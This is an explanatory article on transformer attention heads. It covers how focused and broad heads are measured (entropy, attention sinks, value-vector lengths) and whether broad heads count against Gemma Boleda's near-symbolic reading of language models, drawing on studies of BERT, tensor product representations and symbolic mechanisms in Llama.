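# Broad attention heads in transformers and the near-symbolic reading of language models

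## What an attention head does, and the puzzle of the broad ones

Attention heads are the components of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, that move information from one place in a text to another. Some follow patterns familiar to linguists. In one head, for example, a possessive such as "its" attends mostly to the noun it belongs with. Other heads spread their attention thinly over a whole passage, and nobody has a ready description of what they do. This contrast bears on an old dispute over whether to explain language with discrete categories and rules or with continuous vectors. Gemma Boleda, a computational linguist, has argued that language models combine the two, and her argument draws on both kinds of head.

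### From text to weighted averages

A transformer first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a block of attention heads and a feed-forward network, and each of these computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. It compares the stream to a communication channel, because the stream does no processing itself but lets later layers read whatever earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the final vectors into probabilities for words.

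The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so any exchange between positions has to go through the attention heads. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, set out the computation. At every position *i* the head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score for that pair. A function called the softmax converts the scores into attention weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

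$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}\qquad\qquad o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here α<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of entries in a key. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum makes the weights of one position add up to 1. The square root offsets the tendency of dot products to grow with *d<sub>k</sub>*, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient. A last matrix maps the average back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result to it.

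A small example shows how much a head's output depends on its attention weights. We compute the output at the position of "Its" in the sentence "Its new plant closed", using value vectors with only two entries. In the focused case, "plant" has a scaled score of 5 and the other words have 0. In the broad case, all four scores are equal.

| Word | Value vector | Weight, focused case | Weight, broad case |
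| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its | (0, 2) | 0.0066 | 0.25 |
| new | (2, 4) | 0.0066 | 0.25 |
| plant | (8, 0) | 0.9802 | 0.25 |
| closed | (−2, 2) | 0.0066 | 0.25 |
| **Output at "Its"** | | **(7.84, 0.05)** | **(2, 2)** |

Since *e*<sup>5</sup> is about 148.4, "plant" receives 148.4 / 151.4 of the weight, and the output nearly equals the value vector of "plant". With equal weights the output is (2, 2), which matches none of the four words' value vectors. Four scores of 5 give the same result as four scores of 0, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

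Vaswani and colleagues already saw this blending as a drawback, because averaging over positions reduces what they call the network's "effective resolution". To counter this, they ran several heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that different heads could draw on different positions. Much of the research on attention heads has used BERT, a model that Google researchers released in 2018. Its base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head works with 64.

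### Where a head attends and what it moves

The four matrices of a head work in two pairs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the computation so that the pairs are visible. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the residual stream at position *i*, as a row vector, then

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\qquad\qquad \text{contribution of } j \text{ to } i=\alpha_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}$$

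The matrix W<sub>QK</sub> combines the query and key matrices. It is called the QK circuit and determines where the head attends. W<sub>OV</sub>, the OV circuit, combines the value and output matrices and determines what the head moves from a position it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two circuits are separable. They imagine running a model once to record all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified models they study, which have attention heads but no feed-forward networks, everything computed in the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

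Pictures of attention show only the weights, which the QK circuit produces. Suppose that the OV circuit in the example above turned "plant" into the vector (0, 0). The head would still put 98% of its weight on "plant" and the picture would look the same, but the output would be (0, 0.05), which is almost nothing. Similarly, a picture of a broad head shows that the head draws on many words, but not which of their properties it collects.

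Researchers therefore also ablate heads, removing a head's output or replacing it with something uninformative, and measure what the model then does worse. They also train small classifiers, called probes, to recover a property such as part of speech from the model's internal states. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in those states, but the model may not use it.

The attention patterns possible in a model depend partly on its training task. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides, so every position can attend to every other. Models of the GPT type predict the next token, and in these a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. (The software sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight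 of zero.) In such a model the first word, "Its", could attend only to itself, so any link with "plant" would have to come from "plant" attending back to "Its". Findings about which word attends to which in BERT therefore do not carry over unchanged to today's chatbots, which mostly process text from left to right.

### The specialised heads in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) identified the focused heads in Boleda's argument in *What Does BERT Look At?*. They used each of BERT's 144 heads, without further training, to guess grammatical relations. For a given word, the guess was whichever other word received the most weight from it. They compared the guesses with grammatical annotations of *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested both directions, from the dependent word to the word that governs it and the reverse.

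Many relations are easy to guess from position alone, since the noun that goes with "the" is often the next word. So Clark and colleagues also scored a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation. For determiners and possessives this was the next word to the right, and for direct objects the word two places to the left. They name heads by layer first, so that head 7-6 is head 6 in layer 7. (Boleda's text reverses the order and has "head 7 in layer 6".)

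| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Fixed-distance rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner | "the" → "plant" | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | "plant" → "closed", in "they closed the plant" | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive | "its" → "plant" | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject | "workers" → "left" | 8-2 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | "car" → "plant" | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
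| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The first three rows are impressive, given that nobody taught BERT any grammar. Boleda illustrates head 7-6 with the phrase "its giant Renton, Wash., plant". The head attends sharply from "its" to "plant" across five intervening tokens, whereas a rule that picks the next word would have chosen "giant". Clark and colleagues also found that head 5-4 handles coreference, linking a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention of it with 65% accuracy, compared with 52% for simple matching of the main words and 69% for a small rule-based system.

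The results in the lower rows are weaker. For nouns that modify nouns, the best head is no better than the rule, and no head does well on grammar as a whole. Head 7-6 is also less specialized than its possessive score suggests, since it is the best of all 144 heads for adverbs too, though at 48.8% against 40.2% for the rule. The scoring was somewhat lenient, because for possessives it counted a link to the ending "'s" as correct, although the standard annotation marks a different word. It also ignored attention to the markers that BERT places at the start and end of a passage, which often take much of a head's weight, but Clark and colleagues report that this made little difference for most heads.

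Another limit, more important here, is that a guess counts as correct if the right word gets the most weight, however small that weight is. A head that gave 12% to the right word and slightly less to several others would score as well as one that gave it 95%. The accuracies therefore show that a head's attention lines up with grammar, but the evidence that it is sharp has to come from the attention maps. For GPT-2, a left-to-right model, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) instead measured the proportion of all attention that connects grammatically related words, which avoids this particular problem.

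Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) studied BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* and reached much the same conclusion as Clark and colleagues. They found heads that specialized in single relations, but none that parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. Heads do much better in combination. Clark and colleagues trained a probe on the attention weights of all 144 heads, and it picked the right governing word 61% of the time, or 77% when it also had information about the words themselves. So BERT's attention contains a good deal of grammatical information, but it is scattered over many heads.

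All of this evidence is observational and comes from 2019 work on BERT, now a very old model. Researchers have been slow to move on from it. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models. They found that 30% of the results concerned BERT, or 58% including its variants, and that only 19% of the studies intervened on a model to test for causes. They list near-symbolic mechanisms as an open question.

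A recent causal study supports the idea of specialised heads better than the BERT accuracies do. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) studied two families of left-to-right models, Pythia and Gemma 3. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a minimally different sentence and measured how the prediction changed. For sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" stands in for the missing object of "liked", a few heads accounted for much of the effect, and largely the same heads did so across seven constructions. Strengthening the identified components also made the models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But the study found no such shared mechanism for words like "any" and "ever", which need a setting such as a negation or a question. These results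 show that the processing of grammar is localised for at least some constructions.

### The broad heads

Clark and colleagues also measured how widely each head spreads its attention, using entropy, which rises as the weights even out. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, were very broad. In passages of up to 128 tokens, they typically gave no single word more than about 10% of their weight. Clark and colleagues describe the output of such a head as roughly a "bag-of-vectors" representation of the sentence, a larger-scale version of the (2, 2) in the worked example.

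Boleda sets one of these, head 1-1, beside the possessive head 7-6, and remarks that head 1-1's pattern has no clear interpretation. The two heads differ in depth as well as sharpness. Head 1-1 is in the first layer, so it receives vectors that no other head has changed. In BERT, these vectors encode the token's identity, its position, and which of two text segments it belongs to. Head 7-6 receives vectors that six layers have already processed, which may contain a good deal of information about each word's role in the sentence. Depth alone could explain some of the contrast.

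In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025), Boleda takes specialised heads as evidence of near-symbolic processing, by which she roughly means that a small part of the network handles a single linguistic construct. She infers from broad heads that models also need distributed processing, spread over many units, for other properties that are harder to interpret.

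The second inference was added after the first draft, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (2025), which says only that "Not all heads are near-discrete" and points to the picture of head 1-1. The published version has "all heads are near-discrete" at the same place. This is almost certainly a slip, since the same sentence then gives a broad head as its example.

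The inference is natural, but it draws a conclusion about how a model represents properties of language from attention weights, which are only half of what a head computes. A head that averages over a hundred words could be tracking one simple property of a text, such as its language or topic. It could also be taking part in dozens of unrelated functions, or doing almost nothing. Can we tell these cases apart by how broad a head's attention is? If not, do broad heads count against the near-symbolic reading at all?

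## How to tell whether a head is broad

The picture of head 1-1 shows its attention on a single passage. To compare heads over many texts, researchers usually reduce each set of attention weights to one number, its entropy. Entropy is easy to compute, but it can make a head that draws on a whole passage look focused, and it ignores which words the head favours.

### Attention entropy

The attention entropy at position *i* is

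$$H_i=-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\ln \alpha_{ij}$$

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln *n*, when *n* tokens share the weight evenly. Its exponential, *e*<sup>H</sup>, is easier to interpret. It gives the effective number of tokens, which is how many tokens would have the same entropy if they shared the weight evenly. In the example "Its new plant closed", the focused head has an entropy of 0.12 nats, or 1.13 effective tokens, and the broad head has 1.39 nats, or 4 effective tokens.

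Attention spread evenly over 128 tokens has an entropy of 4.85 nats. Clark and colleagues averaged the entropy of each BERT head over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, and found particularly high values in the first layer. The broad heads typically give no word more than about 10% of their weight, which implies an entropy of at least ln 10, or 2.30 nats. They therefore draw on at least ten effective tokens, and possibly many more.

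Clark and colleagues also measured attention from the marker that BERT places at the start of every input. In the last layer, the average entropy of this attention was 3.89 nats, which makes it as broad as uniform attention over about 49 tokens. Such a broad pattern can still be interpretable. The marker probably attends broadly to collect information from the whole input, because BERT was also trained to judge whether the second half of its input followed the first half in the source text, and it based that judgement on the marker's final vector.

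The maximum entropy grows with the length of the text, so some studies divide the entropy by ln *n* to get a value between 0 and 1. For 128 tokens, 3.89 nats becomes 0.80. The scale is logarithmic, so 0.5 corresponds to about 11 tokens (√128), not 64. In left-to-right models, the maximum also grows within a text, since the tenth token can attend to at most ten tokens.

### Attention sinks

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its weight to one token and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 127 others. Its entropy is 0.81 nats, or 2.2 effective tokens, so it looks focused. But if the favoured token's value vector is close to zero, that token adds almost nothing, and the output is about a tenth of the average of the other tokens' value vectors. This is nearly the same direction as the output of a head that attends evenly to those 127 tokens.

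The entropy comes out low because a large weight on one token hides how the rest is spread. If *s* is that token's weight and H<sub>rest</sub> is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1, then

$$H=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)+(1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

With *s* at 0.9, only a tenth of H<sub>rest</sub> gets through.

| Weight on one token | Remaining weight | Entropy (nats) | Effective tokens | Effective tokens, leaving that token out |
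| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | even over 127 tokens | 3.12 | 23 | 127 |
| 0.9 | even over 127 tokens | 0.81 | 2.2 | 127 |
| 0.9 | all on one other token | 0.33 | 1.4 | 1 |

Tokens like this are common and are called attention sinks. They receive much of a head's weight while contributing little to its output. In BERT, the main sink is the separator, the marker at the end of each stretch of text. It usually occurs twice in a passage of 128 tokens, so evenly spread attention would give the two separators about 1/64 of the weight in total. Clark and colleagues found that separators received over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10.

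Clark and colleagues concluded that attending to the separator is probably a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. In head 8-10, which links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator, which fits this account. If the separator instead collected information about the passage for other heads to read, heads should attend broadly from it, but over 90% of its attention went to itself and the other separator. Clark and colleagues also computed how much small changes in each attention weight affect BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 on, changes in attention to the separator made very little difference.

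The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so unused weight has to go somewhere. In left-to-right models it mostly goes to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on average, in texts of 64 tokens. The share was 99% in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and 77% in the older GPT2-XL. It was still 91% in LLaMA3-8B when the text was a random string of tokens, so this attention sink hardly depends on what the text means. The first token's value vector was also much shorter than those of other tokens, and it cannot contain anything about the rest of the text because the first token can attend only to itself.

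If nearly every head has a sizeable sink, differences in entropy between heads will partly reflect sink size, so it is better to report entropy and sink size separately. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) does this for the BLOOM models, where most heads give the first token either almost no weight or more than 0.8.

Causal evidence also suggests that many sink heads do little. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. Removing a head with a high first-token weight barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while removing other heads sometimes lowered it. Such heads may still matter together. When they pruned 25% of Llama-3.1-8B by this criterion, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but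 perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

Not every sink is a no-op. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual, and setting these to zero changed little. Others had vectors of normal length and added much the same vector to every position, which the paper calls broadcasting. The two kinds had similar attention patterns. A broadcasting sink could hold information about the whole input, so a head with almost zero entropy could be moving global information. In a left-to-right model, only a sink after the first token could do this. For language models, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that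 only sinks with long value vectors have much influence.

Some newer models need sinks less. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, each head has an extra learned score that is included in the softmax but belongs to no token, and *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards its share. The weights on the text then sum to less than 1 and need rescaling before their entropy is computed. Another solution is a learned gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this removed the sink. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, quote a fall in the first token's average share from 46.7% to 4.8%. They could not reproduce the effect in their own models, but these had only about a million parameters.

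According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 uses such a gate in the quarter of its layers that have ordinary attention. A gated head can spread its weights widely and still output almost nothing. The other layers use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size and has no softmax weights, so attention entropy does not apply to them.

### Weights and the length of value vectors

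A token's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its weight, and sinks are the extreme case of this problem. In the broad version of "Its new plant closed", every word has a weight of 0.25, but "plant" has the longest value vector and accounts for 46% of the total length going into the average.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector. In the notation used for the OV circuit, this is

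$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}\rVert=\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert x_j W_{OV}\rVert$$

They applied it to BERT, using the same Wikipedia data as Clark and colleagues. By this measure, the separator contributed little despite its large weights, because its vector tended to be shorter when it received more weight (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so shorter vectors did not cancel out larger weights. Overall, vector lengths within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean. Weights are therefore a tolerable guide for most words in BERT but a very bad one for separators.

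Rarer words also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between vector length and frequency rank was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between attention weight and frequency rank. A broad head that attends evenly to a sentence may therefore still produce an average that leans towards the rarer words, which tend to carry more of the content. The correlations come from averages over all heads, though, so a particular broad head could be an exception.

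The effective number of tokens can also be computed from these lengths, by dividing each by the total and taking the entropy of the resulting shares. For the head with 0.9 of its weight on a sink and the rest spread evenly, the effective number rises from 2.2 to 113 if the sink's value vector is a hundredth as long as the others, but only to 11 if it is a fifth as long. With this much weight on the sink, its vector must therefore be very close to zero for the head to count as broad. The measure also ignores direction, so two long vectors count fully even if they point in opposite directions and cancel in the sum.

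### Heads that are sharp only sometimes

An average can also hide a head's function. Suppose a head attends to exactly one token at the 5% of positions where it has a clear function, and spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens everywhere else. Its average entropy is 0.95 × 4.61, or 4.37 nats, equivalent to attending evenly to 79 tokens. Ranking heads by average entropy would place it among the broadest, although its only clear function uses sharp attention. A head that functions only at possessive pronouns could easily look like this, because they make up a small part of most texts.

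It is unclear how common such heads are. The nearest documented case is head 8-10 in BERT, which attends to the separator by default and so appears focused even then. From attention maps of Gemma-3-4B, Sok and colleagues had the impression that heads keep the same pattern whatever the input, and that the evenly spread ones are mostly in the lower layers, as in BERT. But they did not measure this stability, and a head that changes its behaviour at one word in fifty would be easy to miss. A better check is to record the entropy at every position and look at the lowest values as well as the mean.

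### Heads that are broad but selective

A head that spreads its attention evenly over the 20 tokens about the weather in a 128-token passage has an entropy of ln 20, or 3.00 nats. A head that attended evenly to the 20 most recent tokens, or to 20 unrelated tokens, would have the same entropy, because entropy depends only on the sizes of the attention weights and not on which tokens receive them.

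The weather head would be both broad and easy to describe. Researchers have reported attention units that follow a topic in roughly this way. Finding such a head requires a different comparison, between the share of weight that a class of words receives and its share of the text. In this example, the weather words would make up 16% of the text and receive 100% of the weight.

In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the attention entropy of the 448 heads in Qwen3-0.6B, a small left-to-right model, on 11 tasks. They took the entropy at the last token of each prompt and divided it by ln *n*. Four heads stayed above 0.5 on every task, and three stayed below 0.06. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, where the average prompt has 89 tokens, these cut-offs are equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 9 tokens and 1.3 tokens. This suggests that a head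 can count as high-entropy in this study while concentrating on a tenth of the prompt.

Chen and colleagues then marked the tokens that together received the top half of each head's attention. These were close to the current token in the low-entropy heads but scattered over the prompt in the high-entropy heads, where they included tokens relevant to the reasoning, such as the evidence needed for an answer. Masking the four high-entropy heads did far more damage than masking the three low-entropy heads or any of four random sets.

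| Test | Full model | High-entropy heads masked | Low-entropy heads masked | Random sets masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0–37.0 |
| MMLU | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
| Finding facts in a long text | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0–84.0 |

These heads are clearly important, but breadth may not be the reason. Three of the four are in the first layer, and none of the random sets contained more than one first-layer head, so the damage may come from disrupting that layer. The fourth high-entropy head, in the second layer, was also in one of the random sets, and masking that set lowered the MATH-500 score by only 3 points.

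The claim about relevance is based on a few attention maps, without a count of how many tokens would look relevant by chance. In a short mathematics problem, many would. A first-layer head can favour numbers or content words in general, but its input does not yet show which numbers matter to the problem. The observation that these heads are not uniform seems sound to me only in the sense that they can favour some kinds of token over others.

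Measuring only at the last token would also count a head as consistently high-entropy even if it turns sharp at particular words earlier in the prompt. Low entropy is also a poor guide to function. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had almost the same low entropy, but removing one clearly changed the predictions, while removing the other had almost no effect.

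### The sense of "broad" that the question needs

Boleda's inference from broad heads depends on where a head's output comes from. A head is broad in the relevant sense if, at the positions where it adds something appreciable to the residual stream, the addition combines contributions from many tokens. This can include a head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink, provided that the small remainder has a real effect, but it excludes a head that spreads its weight widely only where it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

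BERT's head 1-1 is very probably broad. It puts no more than about 10% of its attention weight on any one word, which leaves little room for a dominant sink, and differences in vector length of around 22% are too small to make its output focused. Entropy is more likely to be misleading for heads in the middle and upper layers, where large sinks can hide attention that is spread broadly over the other words.

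Boleda also describes head 1-1's pattern as having no clear interpretation. That is a separate claim from breadth, because counting tokens can't establish whether anyone can state which ones the head favours and what it takes from them. For example, the start marker in BERT's last layer spreads its attention over some 49 tokens, but the purpose of that attention is fairly clear.

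## What near-symbolic and distributed mean

Whether a broad head counts as evidence about symbolic processing depends on what "symbolic" and "distributed" mean. Boleda uses both as umbrella terms, "symbolic" for discrete, categorical and localist, and "distributed" for continuous, fuzzy and sub-symbolic. She acknowledges that these words refer to different properties but groups them for her paper. That is reasonable in a survey of a long dispute, but it makes broad heads hard to classify, because they may be distributed in one respect and not in another.

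### Boleda's synthesis

Boleda's first thesis is that language itself is both regular and messy. "A student" takes "is" and never "are", and only verbs take the past-tense ending "-ed". But "a group of students" can take either "is" or "are", because the main noun is singular in form and plural in meaning. In "the frightened child", "frightened" could be a verb form or an adjective like "sad". Word meaning is messier, since no firm rule separates the uses of "fast" from those of "swift". But some distinctions in meaning are sharp, such as between "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device. She concludes that no area of language is completely discrete or completely fuzzy, although grammar is more discrete than word meaning.

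Her second thesis is that language models can process language in both ways, and do. The "can" rests on the nonlinear functions inside neural networks. Her example is the sigmoid:

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid's output is graded near zero, rising from 0.50 to 0.73 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. It rises only from 0.993 to 0.998 as *x* goes from 5 to 6. A unit that receives only large positive or large negative inputs therefore behaves almost like a switch. Attention has the same property, because when a head attends to two tokens with scaled scores *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the softmax gives the first token a weight of σ(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>). The same head can be nearly discrete when the scores differ a lot and graded when they are close.

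The claim that language models process language in both near-symbolic and distributed ways rests on interpretability research, only part of which concerns attention heads. In an older translation model, changing the activation of a single neuron turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from "las partes interesadas" into "los partidos interesados", which switched the gender of the whole phrase. In GPT-2 small, a group of heads completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by identifying the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. As evidence of distributed processing, Boleda cites findings that BERT's estimates of the similarity between two uses of a word match human ratings.

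She calls processing near-symbolic if a small part of the network, which she calls a sub-unit, has a causal role in how the model represents or handles "a single linguistic construct". A sub-unit can be a neuron, a head or something larger, and other sub-units may also be involved.

This definition does not depend on attention weights. A head that averaged over a whole passage to establish its tense would qualify if removing the head damaged only the model's handling of tense. A sharp attention map is not enough to qualify a head, because it does not establish that the head has any causal role.

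The word "single" is also ambiguous. On a loose reading, a head qualifies if it helps with some construct, whatever else it does. Almost any head might qualify on this reading, since removing it might affect some construct slightly. On a strict reading, the head must do nothing else. Boleda cites a manual inspection of GPT-2 small that classed about 90% of its heads as polysemantic, so at most about a tenth could qualify on the strict reading. She seems to lean towards the strict reading, because she treats the remaining 10% as evidence for her view, on the grounds that these heads have only one function even though the model would benefit from their having more.

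Boleda raises a serious objection to her own position. Networks are redundant, so when researchers remove the heads that normally do a job, other heads can partly take over. If each function involves many units and each unit has many functions, the network is distributed by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart's 1986 definition. She answers that models could process everything this way but do not. They handle parts of grammar through components specific enough for researchers to reconstruct the algorithm.

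That answer makes the difference a matter of degree, and Boleda does not say how small or specific a sub-unit has to be. She admits that her definition "is, ironically, fuzzy" and says a more precise one is a pressing need.

The metareviewer of Boleda's paper argued that symbols appeal to most researchers because people can interpret them, so she had to either show that the near-discrete representations in language models are interpretable too or defend symbolic representation on other grounds. She chose the second option and insists that being symbolic is different from being interpretable. So the lack of a clear interpretation for head 1-1 does not by itself make the head non-symbolic. But her evidence consists of mechanisms that somebody managed to interpret, so we can learn little from it about how common near-symbolic mechanisms are among those nobody has interpreted.

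### Symbols with parts

Another reviewer objected that nobody had shown these local mechanisms to work as symbolic components in a larger sense. The best-known account of that sense comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They required complex representations to have constituents that can recur in other representations, and mental processes to be sensitive to that structure. For example, a system that infers "P" from "P and Q" should do so whatever P and Q are, because the rule applies to the form of the expression. They thought such structure explained why people who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They argued that neural networks would lack such structure unless they merely implemented a classical symbol system.

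BERT's head 7-6 falls far short of this standard. It links "its" to "plant", but that doesn't show that BERT builds a representation with "its" and "plant" as parts, or that later layers respond to such a structure. A detector for one construct can be near-symbolic in Boleda's sense without having any constituents.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky has long held that vectors can have constituents. His proposal, the tensor product representation, is explained in McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, of which he is a co-author. Adding up word vectors gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total. A tensor product representation instead multiplies the vector of each word by a vector for its role, and adds up the resulting matrices. Let cats be (1, 0) and dogs (0, 1), let the subject role be (1, 0) and the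 object role (0, 1), and leave out the verb:

$$\text{cats chase dogs: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\text{dogs chase cats: }\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for words and the columns for roles. Multiplying a matrix by the subject vector recovers the subject, which is (1, 0), or cats, for the first matrix and (0, 1), or dogs, for the second.

These matrices are easy to read because each number stands for one word in one role. Rotating the space makes them harder to read but keeps their structure. Suppose singular is (1, 0) and plural is (0, 1). A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both numbers now help represent both values, so the representation is distributed over its units in Hinton's sense. The dot product of singular and plural is still 0, and the dot product of each with itself is still 1. If a head's queries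 and keys were both rotated this way, its attention scores would stay the same.

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a transformer that runs a symbolic program exactly. Each rule in the program has a condition and an action. For example, a rule might find a position whose variables have certain values and copy a value from there. A compiler turns each rule into the weights of one layer. The condition becomes a match between a query and a key, and the action becomes a value vector. Instead of using a softmax, each position attends to a single position whose key matches perfectly. It attends to the leftmost by default if there are several, and does nothing if there are none. A final step resets every variable to one of its permitted values.

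The network is given one example of a template, such as "B V D E" becoming "D E V B", and has to apply the same template to new material, turning "F G H V K L" into "K L V F G H". It correctly completed all nine hand-picked prompts and the first 1,000 examples from each of four test sets. Three of these sets differed systematically from the training data, and models trained on the task struggled with them. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their programming language can express any computable function.

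This is strong evidence about what attention can compute, but not about what training produces, because the researchers set the weights themselves. Their network also has one head per layer, no feed-forward networks and, in places, attention to later positions. In the tests, each variable had its own neurons. The same mathematics applies to a rotated version in which all variables share all neurons, and Smolensky and colleagues expect trained models to look more like the rotated version.

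This network has no broad heads because it was designed that way. Smolensky and colleagues describe an earlier system by Friedman and colleagues in which some heads fetch a value from one position and others count how many positions match. A counting head has to attend to every match, however many there are, yet it carries out one step of an explicit symbolic program.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained models represent structure in this way. They fitted tensor product representations to the vectors that seven language models produced at the period ending a sentence, and separately trained decoders to reconstruct the sentence from the real vectors. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders also reconstructed the sentence perfectly from the fitted vectors. They also report that editing the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" can make the network behave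 as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

The edit comes much closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard than anything in the BERT studies, because it moves a constituent and later processing changes to match. However, the researchers chose the possible roles in advance and make no claim about how a network produces vectors with this structure. The result therefore leaves open what any particular attention head contributes.

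### Abstract variables in a trained model

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of heads that process something like symbols. They showed Llama3-70B, a left-to-right model, two examples of a three-word pattern and the first two words of a third. The pattern was either ABA, as in "cup tree cup", or ABB, as in "cup tree tree". After two ABA examples, the right continuation of "river chalk" is "river". The words were random, so associations between particular words could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

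Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of heads do the work in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last word of each example with the words before it. In "cup tree cup", the second "cup" attends to the first. The head mainly moves the position of the first "cup" within the example, which marks the second one as an A.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, operate at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last words of the examples and predict that another A comes next.
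- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, and copy "river".

To test whether a head carries a variable or a word, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same answer under different rules. One prompt might contain "cup tree cup", which follows the pattern ABA, and end in "river chalk", so the answer is "river", the A. The other would contain "tree cup cup", which follows ABB, and end in "chalk river", so the answer is again "river", but now as the B. They then copied a head's output from the second prompt into the first. The model should still answer "river" if the head carried that word, but switch to "chalk", the B of the first prompt, if the head carried the variable B. Certain heads in the early and middle layers pushed the model towards "chalk". To test retrieval heads, the researchers used pairs with the same rule but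 different answers, and copying the output of certain late heads moved the prediction to the other prompt's answer.

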